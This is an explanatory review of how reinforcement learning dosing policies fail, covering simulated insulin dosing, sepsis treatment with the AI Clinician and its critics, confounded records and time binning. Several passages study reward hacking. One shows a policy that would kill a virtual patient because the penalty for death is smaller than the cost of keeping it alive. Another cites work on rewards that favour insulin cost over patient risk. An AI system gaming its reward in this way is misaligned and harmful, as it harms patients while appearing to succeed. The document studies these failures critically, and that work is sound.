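Suppose that at a glucose of 200 mg/dL the program has tried 0, 1 and 2 units of insulin and estimated their values as −200, −170 and −140. If the network extends this trend in a straight line, it will estimate the value of 5 units as −50, and the program will choose that dose over any it has tried. But 5 units might cause severe hypoglycemia and have a true value of −10,000, and the data don't show at what dose the value starts to fall. Each training update reduces the error only on a small batch of examples, as Fujimoto and colleagues note, and guarantees nothing about the error elsewhere.

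The curve can also have false peaks. A network might assign 3.7 units a far higher value than either 3.6 or 3.8, which makes no physiological sense, and a policy that always picks the highest-valued dose will then choose 3.7. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how TD3, an algorithm by Fujimoto and colleagues, addresses this. TD3 adds a little noise to the next dose when it calculates the target, so that neighboring doses get similar values and narrow peaks flatten out. The noise does not correct a curve that slopes the wrong way over a wide range of doses.

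In dosing, emergencies are among the rarely visited states. As a policy improves during training, it spends less time in severe hypoglycemia, so it collects less new data there. Old data can also be lost. Fox and colleagues' program stored up to a million steps, or about 9.5 years. If it overwrote the oldest steps first, as is usual, many of the early crises were gone before training ended. Their simulated sensor also could not read below 40 mg/dL, so the latest reading was the same whether glucose was 40 or 10.

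### Same program, different seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. It determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory doses and, in a simulator, the meals and sensor errors. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds start with slightly different policies. These give different doses, which produce different data for the next update, so the policies can become very different.

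*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) shows how much results can vary between training runs in a simulated genetic therapy, with 50 seeds per method. One variant of Q-learning used a state that omitted an earlier cause of later events. Its policies split into a tight cluster with low returns and a wide spread with higher returns, a split that the mean did not show. Sixteen of the 50 rarely achieved the causal step that the treatment depended on. When the state included the missing information, all the seeds reached similarly high returns. Glucose control may be prone to the same problem because much of the patient's state is hidden. In the glucose simulation of Tian and colleagues, SAC failed in an average of 19 of the first 100 training episodes, with a standard deviation of 15 across five seeds.

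Published comparisons are also unreliable when they use few training runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a 2021 analysis of video game benchmarks, in which comparisons based on five runs per task showed a false improvement more than half the time. Fox and colleagues used three training runs per patient.

Two policies can have the same average reward and still give different doses to the same patient. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) therefore requires that training almost always produce the identical policy when the data change but the program's internal randomness does not. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only similar behavior, measured over the states that the policies actually visit. This standard is more practical for neural networks, but two policies could meet it and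 still respond differently to a rare emergency. A manufacturer that retrains a controller with a new seed should probably treat the result as a new controller.

### Rewards that favor harm

Even a program that maximizes its reward correctly can be dangerous if the reward is wrong. The clearest case is the early ending that Fox and colleagues had to penalize.

Suppose that glucose is somewhat off target, every step costs 5 points, and 200 steps remain. Discounted at 0.99, the remaining cost is

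5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 433

Suppose the simulation stops when glucose reaches a fatal level, and the designer has set a penalty of 50 points for that. Ending the run at once loses 50 points, while keeping the virtual patient alive loses 433. An overdose takes time to work, but if it takes two hours at 5 points a step, the policy still loses only about 146 points, 107 for the steps and 39 for the discounted penalty. A well-trained policy will therefore kill the virtual patient, because this loses about a third as many points as keeping it alive.

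To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed the total loss in the worst possible future. A loss of c at every step forever adds up to c / (1 − γ), or 100c at a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty above 500 would be enough here. Fox and colleagues use a risk score that reaches about 400 at a glucose of 10 mg/dL, where the simulation stops. An endless run at that level would add up to about 40,000, well below their penalty of 100,000. On a subset of six patients, adding the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.

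*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a penalty of 10,000, but its runs last at most 48 hours, so there is less future negative reward to escape. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward instead. Each step then earned a positive reward unless glucose was below about 36 or above about 570.

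Even a large penalty has little effect on an average if the disaster it penalizes is rare. A penalty of 100,000 points that applies in one run out of 10,000 lowers the average return by 10 points. A program that maximizes the average will therefore choose doses that carry this risk if they also make glucose slightly smoother and that adds 11 points a run.

A reward can also measure the wrong thing. In a test case that researchers deliberately built this way, the reward mostly reflects money, while the true goal is low health risk. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the reward as prioritizing the cost of insulin, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds hospital visits. The resulting policy keeps costs down but does not minimize the risk to the patient. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which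 uses the same test, distinguishes such cases from misweighting, where the reward includes every relevant goal but in the wrong proportions. Misweighting is probably more common in practice, since few hospitals would train a policy on insulin prices alone. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a program that also orders tests, and loses points for bad results, might stop ordering blood tests.

Having a language model write the reward does not solve this. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested the approach on three tasks, including insulin dosing. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the goal, the reward it wrote was often no closer to the intended one than when it was given no description. Asking for preferences between pairs of imagined outcomes and fitting the reward to the answers worked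 better.

### Failures measured in glucose simulators

Fox and colleagues (2020) still provide the most detailed figures. In their experiments, a policy's performance rose and fell sharply during training, so the failure rate depended heavily on which version they tested.

| Controller | Ten-day runs with glucose below 5 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, last version | Almost half |
| Learned policy, version with lowest risk on validation data | Nearly a fifth |
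| Same, after discarding versions that let glucose fall below 30 | 0.07% |
| PID | 0.12% |
| PID with meal announcements | 0.00% |

Real people would eat sugar when their glucose was low, but the simulated patients never did, so these rates overstate deaths. They are still a good measure of how often the dosing went badly wrong. The version with the lowest average risk failed often, and a simple filter removed nearly all of the failures. Varying the meals and sensor noise between training runs also reduced failures, from 2.05 to 0.15 percent on seven difficult patients.

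More training on a patient did not always make a policy safer. A policy transferred from another virtual patient had no failures at first. After 100 days of training on the new patient, its failure rate rose to 0.5 percent, then fell to 0.22 percent by the end. Fox and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to treat too aggressively.

Newer algorithms still have this problem. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2025) tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. PPO failed in 2.79 percent of cases in virtual adults and 4.93 percent in virtual adolescents. A version that returned to the last safe policy whenever time in range got worse reduced these rates to 0.38 and 1.42 percent.

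Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, report that a SAC policy swung between extremes and drove a virtual adult's glucose toward zero. Their own policy kept the same patient stable. It maximizes roughly

average return + (β/2) × variance of the return

with β = −0.01, so it gives up some average reward to avoid widely varying results. The comparison is hard on SAC, though. Both policies received only the current glucose reading, with no record of past insulin, and estimated values with a simple linear formula instead of a deep network. The authors show one patient profile and give no failure rate. The result fits the earlier point about averages, but it does not show how a well-designed SAC controller would do.

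### Random doses and unforeseen doses

During training, a SAC policy draws its doses at random, so the same patient in the same state may get 1 unit or 3. A finished policy usually doesn't draw at random. In their tests, Fox and colleagues replaced the random draw with the dose at the center of the curve it was drawn from, and Tian and colleagues also turned off random exploration. The failures in the table above therefore did not come from random draws, and the policy would have given the same fatal dose every time for the same history of glucose and insulin.

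Switching off exploration eliminates the first problem but does not affect the second. Doses are then deterministic, so an investigator with the log can reproduce an erratic dose exactly. Finding an erratic dose before it is given is much harder because there are too many possible states to check. Each of the 48 glucose readings in the policy's state is a whole number from 40 to 400, which allows 361⁴⁸ possible glucose histories, a number with 123 digits, before counting the insulin doses.

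Developers can only test a sample of these, and a sample can easily miss the dangerous ones. The transferred policies failed in 20 of 9,000 test runs, but Fox and colleagues found no failures when they looked at only the first five test seeds. Those seeds covered 450 runs, or more than 12 years of simulated treatment. At the overall failure rate, 450 independent runs would include no failures more than a third of the time. Shortening each run from ten days to three reduced the 20 failures to 5.

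## Why learning from patient records produces doses clinicians would not give

In offline learning, clinicians chose every dose in the data. The trained policy can still recommend doses that those clinicians would have refused to give. If training overestimates the benefit of a dose, no bad result corrects the estimate, because the policy's doses are not given to patients during training.

### Rare doses with perfect records

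Suppose clinicians gave a common dose to 200 patients in similar condition, and 180 of them lived. They gave a much higher dose to four other patients in that condition, and all four lived. Survival in the records is 90 percent for the common dose and 100 percent for the high one, so a program that picks the dose with the best average survival will choose the high dose.

Four survivals are weak evidence. If true survival with the high dose were only 80 percent, the chance that all four patients would live is

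0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A dose with twice the death rate of the common one would therefore have a perfect record about two times in five. A state may also have several rare doses, any of which could look best by chance. If there are five such doses, each given to four patients and each with a true survival rate of 80 percent, the chance of at least one perfect record is 1 − (1 − 0.41)⁵, or about 93 percent. This is the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum, but here more training on the same records does not reduce it.

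Requiring a minimum number of cases for each treatment helps only a little. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, the policy whose hazardous decisions Festor and colleagues later counted. They divided treatment into 25 combinations, with five levels of each drug. For each combination, they counted how often patients moved from one of the 750 states to another, and they calculated the best policy from these counts. They left out any combination that clinicians had used fewer than five times in a state. This rule would exclude the treatment given to the four patients in the example, but a treatment with a true survival rate of 80 percent still has a 33 percent chance of showing five survivals in five cases.

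### What Trajectory Inspection found

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code and the same database, MIMIC-III, which holds intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They then looked for states where the policy's advice was far from normal practice.

In one such state, patients' measurements were mostly normal apart from a slightly high white blood cell count. The state occurred 632 times in the training data. The most common treatment, which clinicians chose 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, a combination clinicians had chosen six times.

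All six of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92 percent) who got the common treatment. If the two treatments were equally good, all six would survive about 60 percent of the time. Even if the true survival rate with the rare treatment were only 61 percent, all six would survive about one time in twenty.

One patient was in this state while recovering from heart bypass surgery. Her clinicians had already reduced or stopped both treatments, and a scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, probably increasing her risk of fluid overload.

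Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the policy's recommendation:

| In these 100 states | Common practice | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of decisions in the records | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Average number of cases per state | 154.5 | 6.4 |
| States with a vasopressor | 1 | 87 |
| States with a large vasopressor dose | Not reported | 49 |

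A large dose here means one in the upper half of all nonzero doses. These figures come from the 100 most extreme states, so they do not describe the whole policy, but those states cover 26 percent of the training data.

Chance would produce a similar preference for vasopressors, so the preference may not be a medical discovery. Of the 25 combinations, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include a large dose of it. A program that picked at random would recommend a vasopressor in about 80 of the 100 states and a large dose in about 40. The comparison is rough, because the minimum of five cases rules out some combinations. Still, the observed counts of 87 and 49 are close enough to these numbers that lucky records could explain much of the pattern.

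### Sicker patients receive more drug

More records would shrink the errors that come from small samples. They would not correct a bias in how clinicians chose the doses. Suppose that 2,000 patients received either a low or a high dose:

| Patients | Survived on low dose | Survived on high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 855 of 900 (95%) | 97 of 100 (97%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
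| All | 895 of 1,000 (90%) | 637 of 1,000 (64%) |

The high dose is better for both groups. It looks much worse overall because clinicians gave it mostly to people who were likely to die anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the state does not include severity, the program will learn to withhold a drug that saves lives. More records of the same kind would make its estimates more precise without correcting this error.

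Adding severity to the state solves the problem in this example, but hospital clinicians also respond to things the database may not contain, such as how a patient looks or what the surgeon found. No statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

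In one set of sepsis experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. Almost no records showed such patients left untreated, so the estimated value of not treating them was little more than a guess, but it was higher than the estimate for aggressive treatment.

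In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) also found that their policy departed from doctors' practice in the sickest patients, those who scored above 15 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. The researchers attributed this to the small number of records and suggested that it might be unwise to rely on the policy for these patients, whom a bad dose could harm most.

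Missing treatment history can also push doses up. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a sepsis policy with and without the total of earlier doses in the state. Without that total, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every decision. They attribute this to clinicians holding back further doses from patients who have already had a lot of treatment, and who tend to do worse. Low doses therefore often come before bad outcomes, which makes high doses look better than they are. Lu and colleagues note that three earlier deep learning policies for sepsis, including the one by Raghu and colleagues, left treatment history out.

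### Rewarding only survival

The AI Clinician's only reward came after the last of up to 20 decisions. It was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. In training data, a death like his counts against every dose of fluid and vasopressor the patient received. Ji and colleagues simulated the policy's treatment for him five times, and he survived in all five simulations. Careful use of fluids and vasopressors could hardly have saved him, because he would still have had the tumor.

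The reward also gives the policy no incentive to take a patient off a drug. Clinicians would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch for a while before discharge, but the policy earned the same 100 points for a surviving patient whether or not this happened. Among real patients who left intensive care and survived, 4.9 percent had a vasopressor dose in their last recorded interval, compared with 52.8 percent in simulated stays under the learned policy that ended the same way.

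How the developers prepared the data probably also contributed. They cut off long stays after 20 steps and attached the final outcome there, so a patient still in critical condition appeared to leave at once. The four-hour intervals also hid whether clinicians had stopped a drug before the patient left.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues originally gave two main pieces of evidence for the AI Clinician. In a second database, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended.

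In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found that in most of the 500 models behind the original results, a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the clinicians. This suggested that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

The AI Clinician's developers replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that the evaluation gives weight to patients whose real treatment matched the policy. For a policy of no drugs, those are the healthiest patients, who needed none. The developers argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from this bias, because the system recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

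The first half of the reply is convincing, but the second half is less so because patients who happen to match any policy may be unusual in some other way. Gottesman and colleagues found that, with a similar model, an average of only 25 out of 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, were among those who wrote that paper, which appeared several months before the AI Clinician did.

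Gottesman and colleagues also undermined the argument that recommended doses must be good because patients who received them died least often. They plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the familiar U shape, with the lowest death rate at zero. The same graphs for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant that the patient was very sick.

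Another part of the critique is weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version of the model and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mm Hg for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. But they used hourly data and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. As the developers replied, this was a different model, and the patient's real clinicians had also tolerated a pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours. Ji and colleagues' findings are stronger evidence because they used the developers' own code.

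The developers also wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest treatments that clinicians almost never used. As evidence, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of clinicians had taken the suggested action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5 percent or fewer had, so both sides' figures can be right.

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as blood pressure, since otherwise the policy cannot learn what vasopressors are for. The developers answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that improving a measurement can harm the patient in the long run. Survival is the right goal, but a reward based on it gives the program very little information about each dose. A reward based on blood pressure gives much more, but may train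 the program to pursue the wrong goal.

The developers described their system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They intended it as a basis for advice that a clinician could reject.

However, a clinician's review may not offer much protection. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 228 critical care physicians made decisions about six written cases. AI advice moved their decisions toward the recommended treatment but did not significantly change the quality of those decisions. The physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when they saw it directly, with fewer options.

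### Sudden jumps in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a sudden change in dose quickly changes blood pressure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a learned policy made such changes.

They adapted the method of Raghu and colleagues, whose reward at each step before the last was

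r = −0.025 · (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0) − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate)

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −2 and +2, so it cannot outweigh the final reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death. None of these terms contains the dose, so the reward does not penalize a jump from no vasopressor to the maximum. The policy also picks the dose combination with the highest Q-value separately at each decision. If a low and a high dose have almost the same Q-value, a small change in one blood test can switch the policy from one to the other.

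Jia and colleagues counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had at least one jump between zero and the top dose level (0.786 µg/kg/min) in a single step. They then retrained the policy with two changes. They added the latest change in vasopressor dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · max( |new dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0 )

| | Patients with a maximum jump | Share of decisions with a vasopressor | Estimated value |
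|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Retrained policy | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The retraining removed more than three quarters of the maximum jumps, though they were still three times as common as under clinicians. It is unclear from the experiment which of the two changes caused most of this reduction. The penalty may have had little effect on its own, because the recommended dose is the one with the highest Q-value. A slight adjustment to the network usually changes neither that dose nor the penalty, so training gets little guidance on how to reduce the penalty.

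The threshold also misses a jump from the lowest nonzero dose level, 0.04, to 0.786, because the change of 0.746 falls just below the penalty cutoff. That jump would not appear in the count of maximum jumps either. However, Jia and colleagues report that dose changes became smoother overall.

The retrained policy lost about three quarters of the first policy's estimated advantage over clinicians. Smoother dosing may be somewhat less beneficial. Much of the advantage may also never have been real, since the estimate came from a model of patients fitted to old records.

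### How modeling choices change the doses

Before training, researchers have to make many choices that medical facts don't settle. Lu and colleagues varied five of these choices, using the records of 7,956 sepsis patients.

The most troubling result is that the recommended doses depended on which kind of neural network summarized the patient's history. Lu and colleagues compared two standard kinds, LSTM and GRU, which perform about equally well on many tasks. The policy with GRU recommended fluids much more often. When they also left out treatment history, this policy recommended the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressor most of the time. Nobody could have predicted from medicine or statistics which network would lead to more aggressive treatment.

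The doses also depended on the reward and on the length of the time intervals. The study's standard reward was the change in a patient's predicted risk of death from one step to the next. Policies trained with a reward based on long-term outcomes gave large amounts of fluid more often, and one version chose the maximum in 40 percent of its decisions.

Even changing the random seed changed the recommended treatments, especially for vasopressors, but the policies' estimated values stayed similar. The records were not enough to determine which of several quite different treatments was best. A team that trained only one of these policies would not have seen that they disagreed, and could have reported a policy that appeared to beat clinicians.

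Some faults appeared in more than one version. In patients with a SOFA score below 5, both the LSTM and GRU policies were five to seven times as likely as physicians to give a vasopressor. In the sickest patients, the policies rarely gave the maximum doses that physicians commonly used. Versions can share the same confounding, so their agreement does not prove that a dose is right. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations where many versions agree, then having specialists check those recommendations and estimating their effects with more stable methods.

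Gottesman and colleagues found the same fragility in a simpler program. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 percent.

Limiting the treatments a policy can choose from can also distort it. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

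### Imitating the end of treatment

A program that stays close to clinicians' decisions avoids many strange doses, but it can copy a decision without the reason for it. When a patient is dying and further treatment seems pointless, clinicians may stop vasopressors and focus on comfort. Databases often do not record this change of goal, so the data show only a very sick patient whose dose went down.

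Ren and Liao (2026) call the copying of such patterns toxic mimicry in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They compare two programs trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT predicts the clinicians' next dose from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and a target return. HCT-RL does not receive the earlier doses. It also estimates Q-values, with a penalty on those of doses missing from the records.

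For each test patient, Ren and Liao replaced the lactate readings with a series of values from low to very high and changed nothing else. Treatment guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. HCT-RL increased its average treatment by about 10 percent, but MedDT reduced it by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels, then raised it partway back at the highest levels. Yet MedDT had done better on both standard measures, with doses much closer to those of clinicians and a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

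The test is useful because it is easy to run and puts nobody at risk, and a policy that fails it needs investigation. The explanation for the drop is less certain, because Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care and could not check whether those patients caused it. They also followed the AI Clinician's data pipeline, which excludes patients whose vasopressors had been stopped and who died within a day of the end of the data. If they kept that filter, it removed many of the clearest cases. The lactate results come from one training run per program, and they combine fluid and vasopressor into a single number, so it is unclear which of the two MedDT cut.

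It is also unclear whether withholding earlier doses from the program is a good remedy. Lu and colleagues got their most excessive policies when they did much the same thing. Earlier doses can indicate that clinicians have given up on a patient, and a program may copy that. But a safe policy also needs to account for how much drug the patient has already had. HCT-RL could therefore err in the opposite direction by treating too much, and none of Ren and Liao's tests would detect it.

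## How the timing of records misleads a dosing policy

Hospital staff take readings and give doses at irregular times. A nurse may check a patient's glucose twice in ten minutes and then not again for five hours. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for evenly spaced decisions, so researchers usually rearrange the records into equal time steps before training. This can put a dose before the reading that prompted it, and a policy trained on those records may then learn the wrong effect for the drug.

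### Binning

The usual method is binning, which divides each patient's stay into windows of equal length and reduces each window to one set of measurements and one dose. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the standard version for sepsis, which uses four-hour windows from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after, so each patient has at most 18 steps. Windows with no reading for a measurement need an estimated value. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) carries the last reading forward or, if there is none, uses the median for that measurement.

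Averaging the records within a time window hides extreme values. Glucose readings of 50 and 190 mg/dL average 120, which looks healthy even though the patient had severe hypoglycemia. Averaging also merges separate dosing decisions. If a patient receives insulin at 2 units an hour for two hours and then at 6 units an hour for two more, the four-hour average is 4 units an hour, a rate the clinicians never set.

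### One rise in glucose, before and after binning

Suppose that a patient on an insulin infusion has these records:

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 125 | 2 |
| 11:00 | 135 | 2 |
| 13:00 | 250 | 2 |
| 13:20 | No reading | Nurse raises it to 5 |
| 15:00 | 190 | 5 |
| 17:00 | 160 | 5 |
| 19:00 | 140 | 5 |

Glucose rose, the nurse gave more insulin, and glucose fell. Dividing the day into four-hour windows starting at 08:00, 12:00 and 16:00 gives mean glucose values of 130, 220 and 150. Insulin in the middle window averages 4 units an hour, because the patient got 2 units an hour for 80 minutes and 5 for the other 160.

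A common rule pairs each dose with the measurements from the window before it, so that the policy never uses a reading from after the dose. Under this rule, the program learns from two steps:

| Window of the dose | Glucose before | Insulin | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 16:00 | 130 | 4 | 220 |
| 16:00 to 20:00 | 220 | 5 | 150 |

The second row looks reasonable, but in the first, the nurse seems to double the insulin of a patient with normal glucose, whose glucose then rises by 90. The nurse gave the extra insulin because of the reading of 250, but binning makes the reading look like a result of the insulin, an error called causal inversion.

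Reversing the order of events could do more harm when glucose is low. A nurse who sees a glucose reading of 60 mg/dL cuts the insulin. Once the records are grouped into time bins, the nurse may appear to have cut insulin at a normal glucose and caused hypoglycemia. A program trained on many such records could learn to avoid the reduction that protects the patient.

### Inversions in intensive care records

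*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris, measured how often this happens, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Frost and colleagues looked for insulin changes that were probably reactions to a glucose reading. They found 39,342 increases after a reading above 180 mg/dL, and 2,049 decreases or stops after a reading below 70 mg/dL.

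In more than 70 percent of these pairs, both records fell in the same window, so the rule above reverses their order. The share was high even with one-hour windows and grew as the windows got longer. Binning also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and often merged separate insulin changes into one.

Simple arithmetic explains why shorter windows help so little. If a nurse reacts d minutes after a reading and each window lasts W minutes, a boundary falls between the two events with probability d/W, so

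share inverted = 1 − d/W

The median delay was 14 minutes for increases. At that delay, one-hour windows invert 77 percent of pairs and four-hour windows invert 94 percent. A 15-minute window would invert only 7 percent, but most windows would then contain no glucose reading. The median delay for decreases was 8 minutes, so the pairs that matter most for hypoglycemia are even more likely to be inverted.

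These counts describe the records, not the policies trained on them. An earlier simulation shows that coarse time windows can reverse what a program learns about a treatment. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, simulated a spring-like system in which an action was more likely when recent measurements were low. They averaged the measurements over windows of different lengths and estimated the action's effect from each. With windows of 20 or 25 steps, one part of the estimated effect had the wrong sign. For insulin, such an error would make the program expect a higher dose to raise glucose.

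Schulam and Saria kept every action at its exact time within the window and gave the program the correct values for the rest of the system. Averaging the measurements was therefore enough to cause the error. When actions did not depend on earlier measurements, all window lengths gave accurate estimates, so the bias is a form of confounding. Clinicians respond to particular readings at particular times, and averaging removes the information that explains their decisions.

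### Seeing the result before choosing the dose

Pairing each dose with measurements from its own time window fixes the inversion but introduces a look-ahead error, in which the program learns to choose a dose partly from that dose's own effect. In the insulin example, the events now appear in the right order, with glucose of 220, then insulin at 4 units an hour, then glucose of 150. But the figure of 220 includes the reading at 15:00, which came 100 minutes after the nurse raised the insulin. *Off by a Beat* (Tang et al., 2025) addresses this error.

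Drugs that act fast make the problem worse. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 55 mm Hg at noon. Clinicians start a vasopressor ten minutes later, and the next three hourly readings are all 75. The average for the window is (55 + 75 + 75 + 75) / 4 = 70. In the records, a patient with an acceptable pressure of 70 gets a vasopressor. A policy trained on many such cases may recommend the drug for patients whose pressure is 70 without it. Its training data will also contain few examples of the untreated pressure of 55 that led clinicians to give the drug.

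At the bedside, the policy chooses a dose at noon, before the later readings exist. It has to use older measurements, and when treatment works quickly, these differ from the readings it was trained on. A retrospective test on the same binned records would not reveal the problem, because those records include the later readings.

### Why one correction causes the other error

Both errors arise because each window averages readings from before and after the dose together. A program that uses the dose's own window gets readings from after the decision, while one that uses the previous window misses the reading that prompted the decision and counts it as part of the outcome. Frost and colleagues found their many inversions using the previous window, which is the recommended practice. Shorter windows reduce both errors but eliminate them only if the windows are shorter than the time clinicians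 take to react.

More patients would not solve the problem either. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, examined when records that merge different patient histories can still determine the value of a policy. In their analysis, each recorded outcome has a weight:

w(h, a) = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

Here h is the patient's full history, π(a | h) is the chance that the new policy would give treatment a, and μ(a | h) is the chance that clinicians gave it. They proved that the merged records determine the policy's value for all possible outcomes only if, for each treatment, all histories merged into the same record have the same weight.

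Suppose some patients with an average glucose of 120 were steady and others swung between 50 and 190, and clinicians reduced insulin in 10 percent of the steady patients and 90 percent of the others. To estimate what would happen if everybody got a reduction, we must count each steady patient who had one 1/0.1 = 10 times, and each of the other patients who had one 1/0.9 = about 1.1 times. If the record keeps only the average, nobody can tell which weight each patient should get. The proof covers a single decision, and a sepsis record may contain 18, but more decisions do not restore the lost information.

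### A simulated trial of binned data

Frost and colleagues also tested how binning affects the finished policy. They used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, with 18 for training, six for choosing among versions of a policy and six for the final test. A partly trained policy stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. Each insulin infusion rate it set stayed in place for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

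The simulated clinician produced 10 million steps of data, which the researchers prepared in four ways. One version kept the original timings. An interpolated version treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, even when the rate had not changed. The other two grouped the data into two-hour and four-hour bins. The researchers trained one program on each version to imitate the recorded doses and two to search for better doses while staying close to the recorded ones. They repeated each combination 50 times with different random seeds.

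| Training data | Performance in the simulator | Estimate from the records alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original timings | Both searching programs clearly beat the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute decisions | One searching program slightly beat the clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour bins | No program beat the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour bins | Every program did worse than the clinician | Far too high |

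Policies trained on four-hour bins scored up to 60 percent lower than those trained on the original timings. Scores run from 0 for random dosing to 1 for the best score in the experiment, so a 60 percent lower score does not mean 60 percent less time in range. The lower scores do reflect danger to the virtual patients. When the imitating program learned from binned data, nearly all of its runs ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

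The estimates from the records were 1.5 to 3 times better than the returns the policies achieved. The estimation method trains a second network to predict the policy's return from the same data. If the binned data contain a false sequence in which extra insulin seems harmless, the policy learns to give the extra insulin and the second network learns to predict a good return for it. A research team with only hospital records would have seen a large apparent improvement over clinicians and might have proposed a trial in patients.

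The trial does not show how much of the damage came from causal inversion. A program trained on four-hour bins learns to choose doses as if each will last four hours, but in the test, doses lasted about 65 minutes on average and never more than two hours. This mismatch could cause poor dosing even if every event were in the right order. Frost and colleagues also tested the policies with decisions every ten minutes, but not every four hours, the schedule that matches the coarsest training data. They also did not compare the two ways of pairing doses with measurements, so it is unclear whether inversion or look-ahead is worse.

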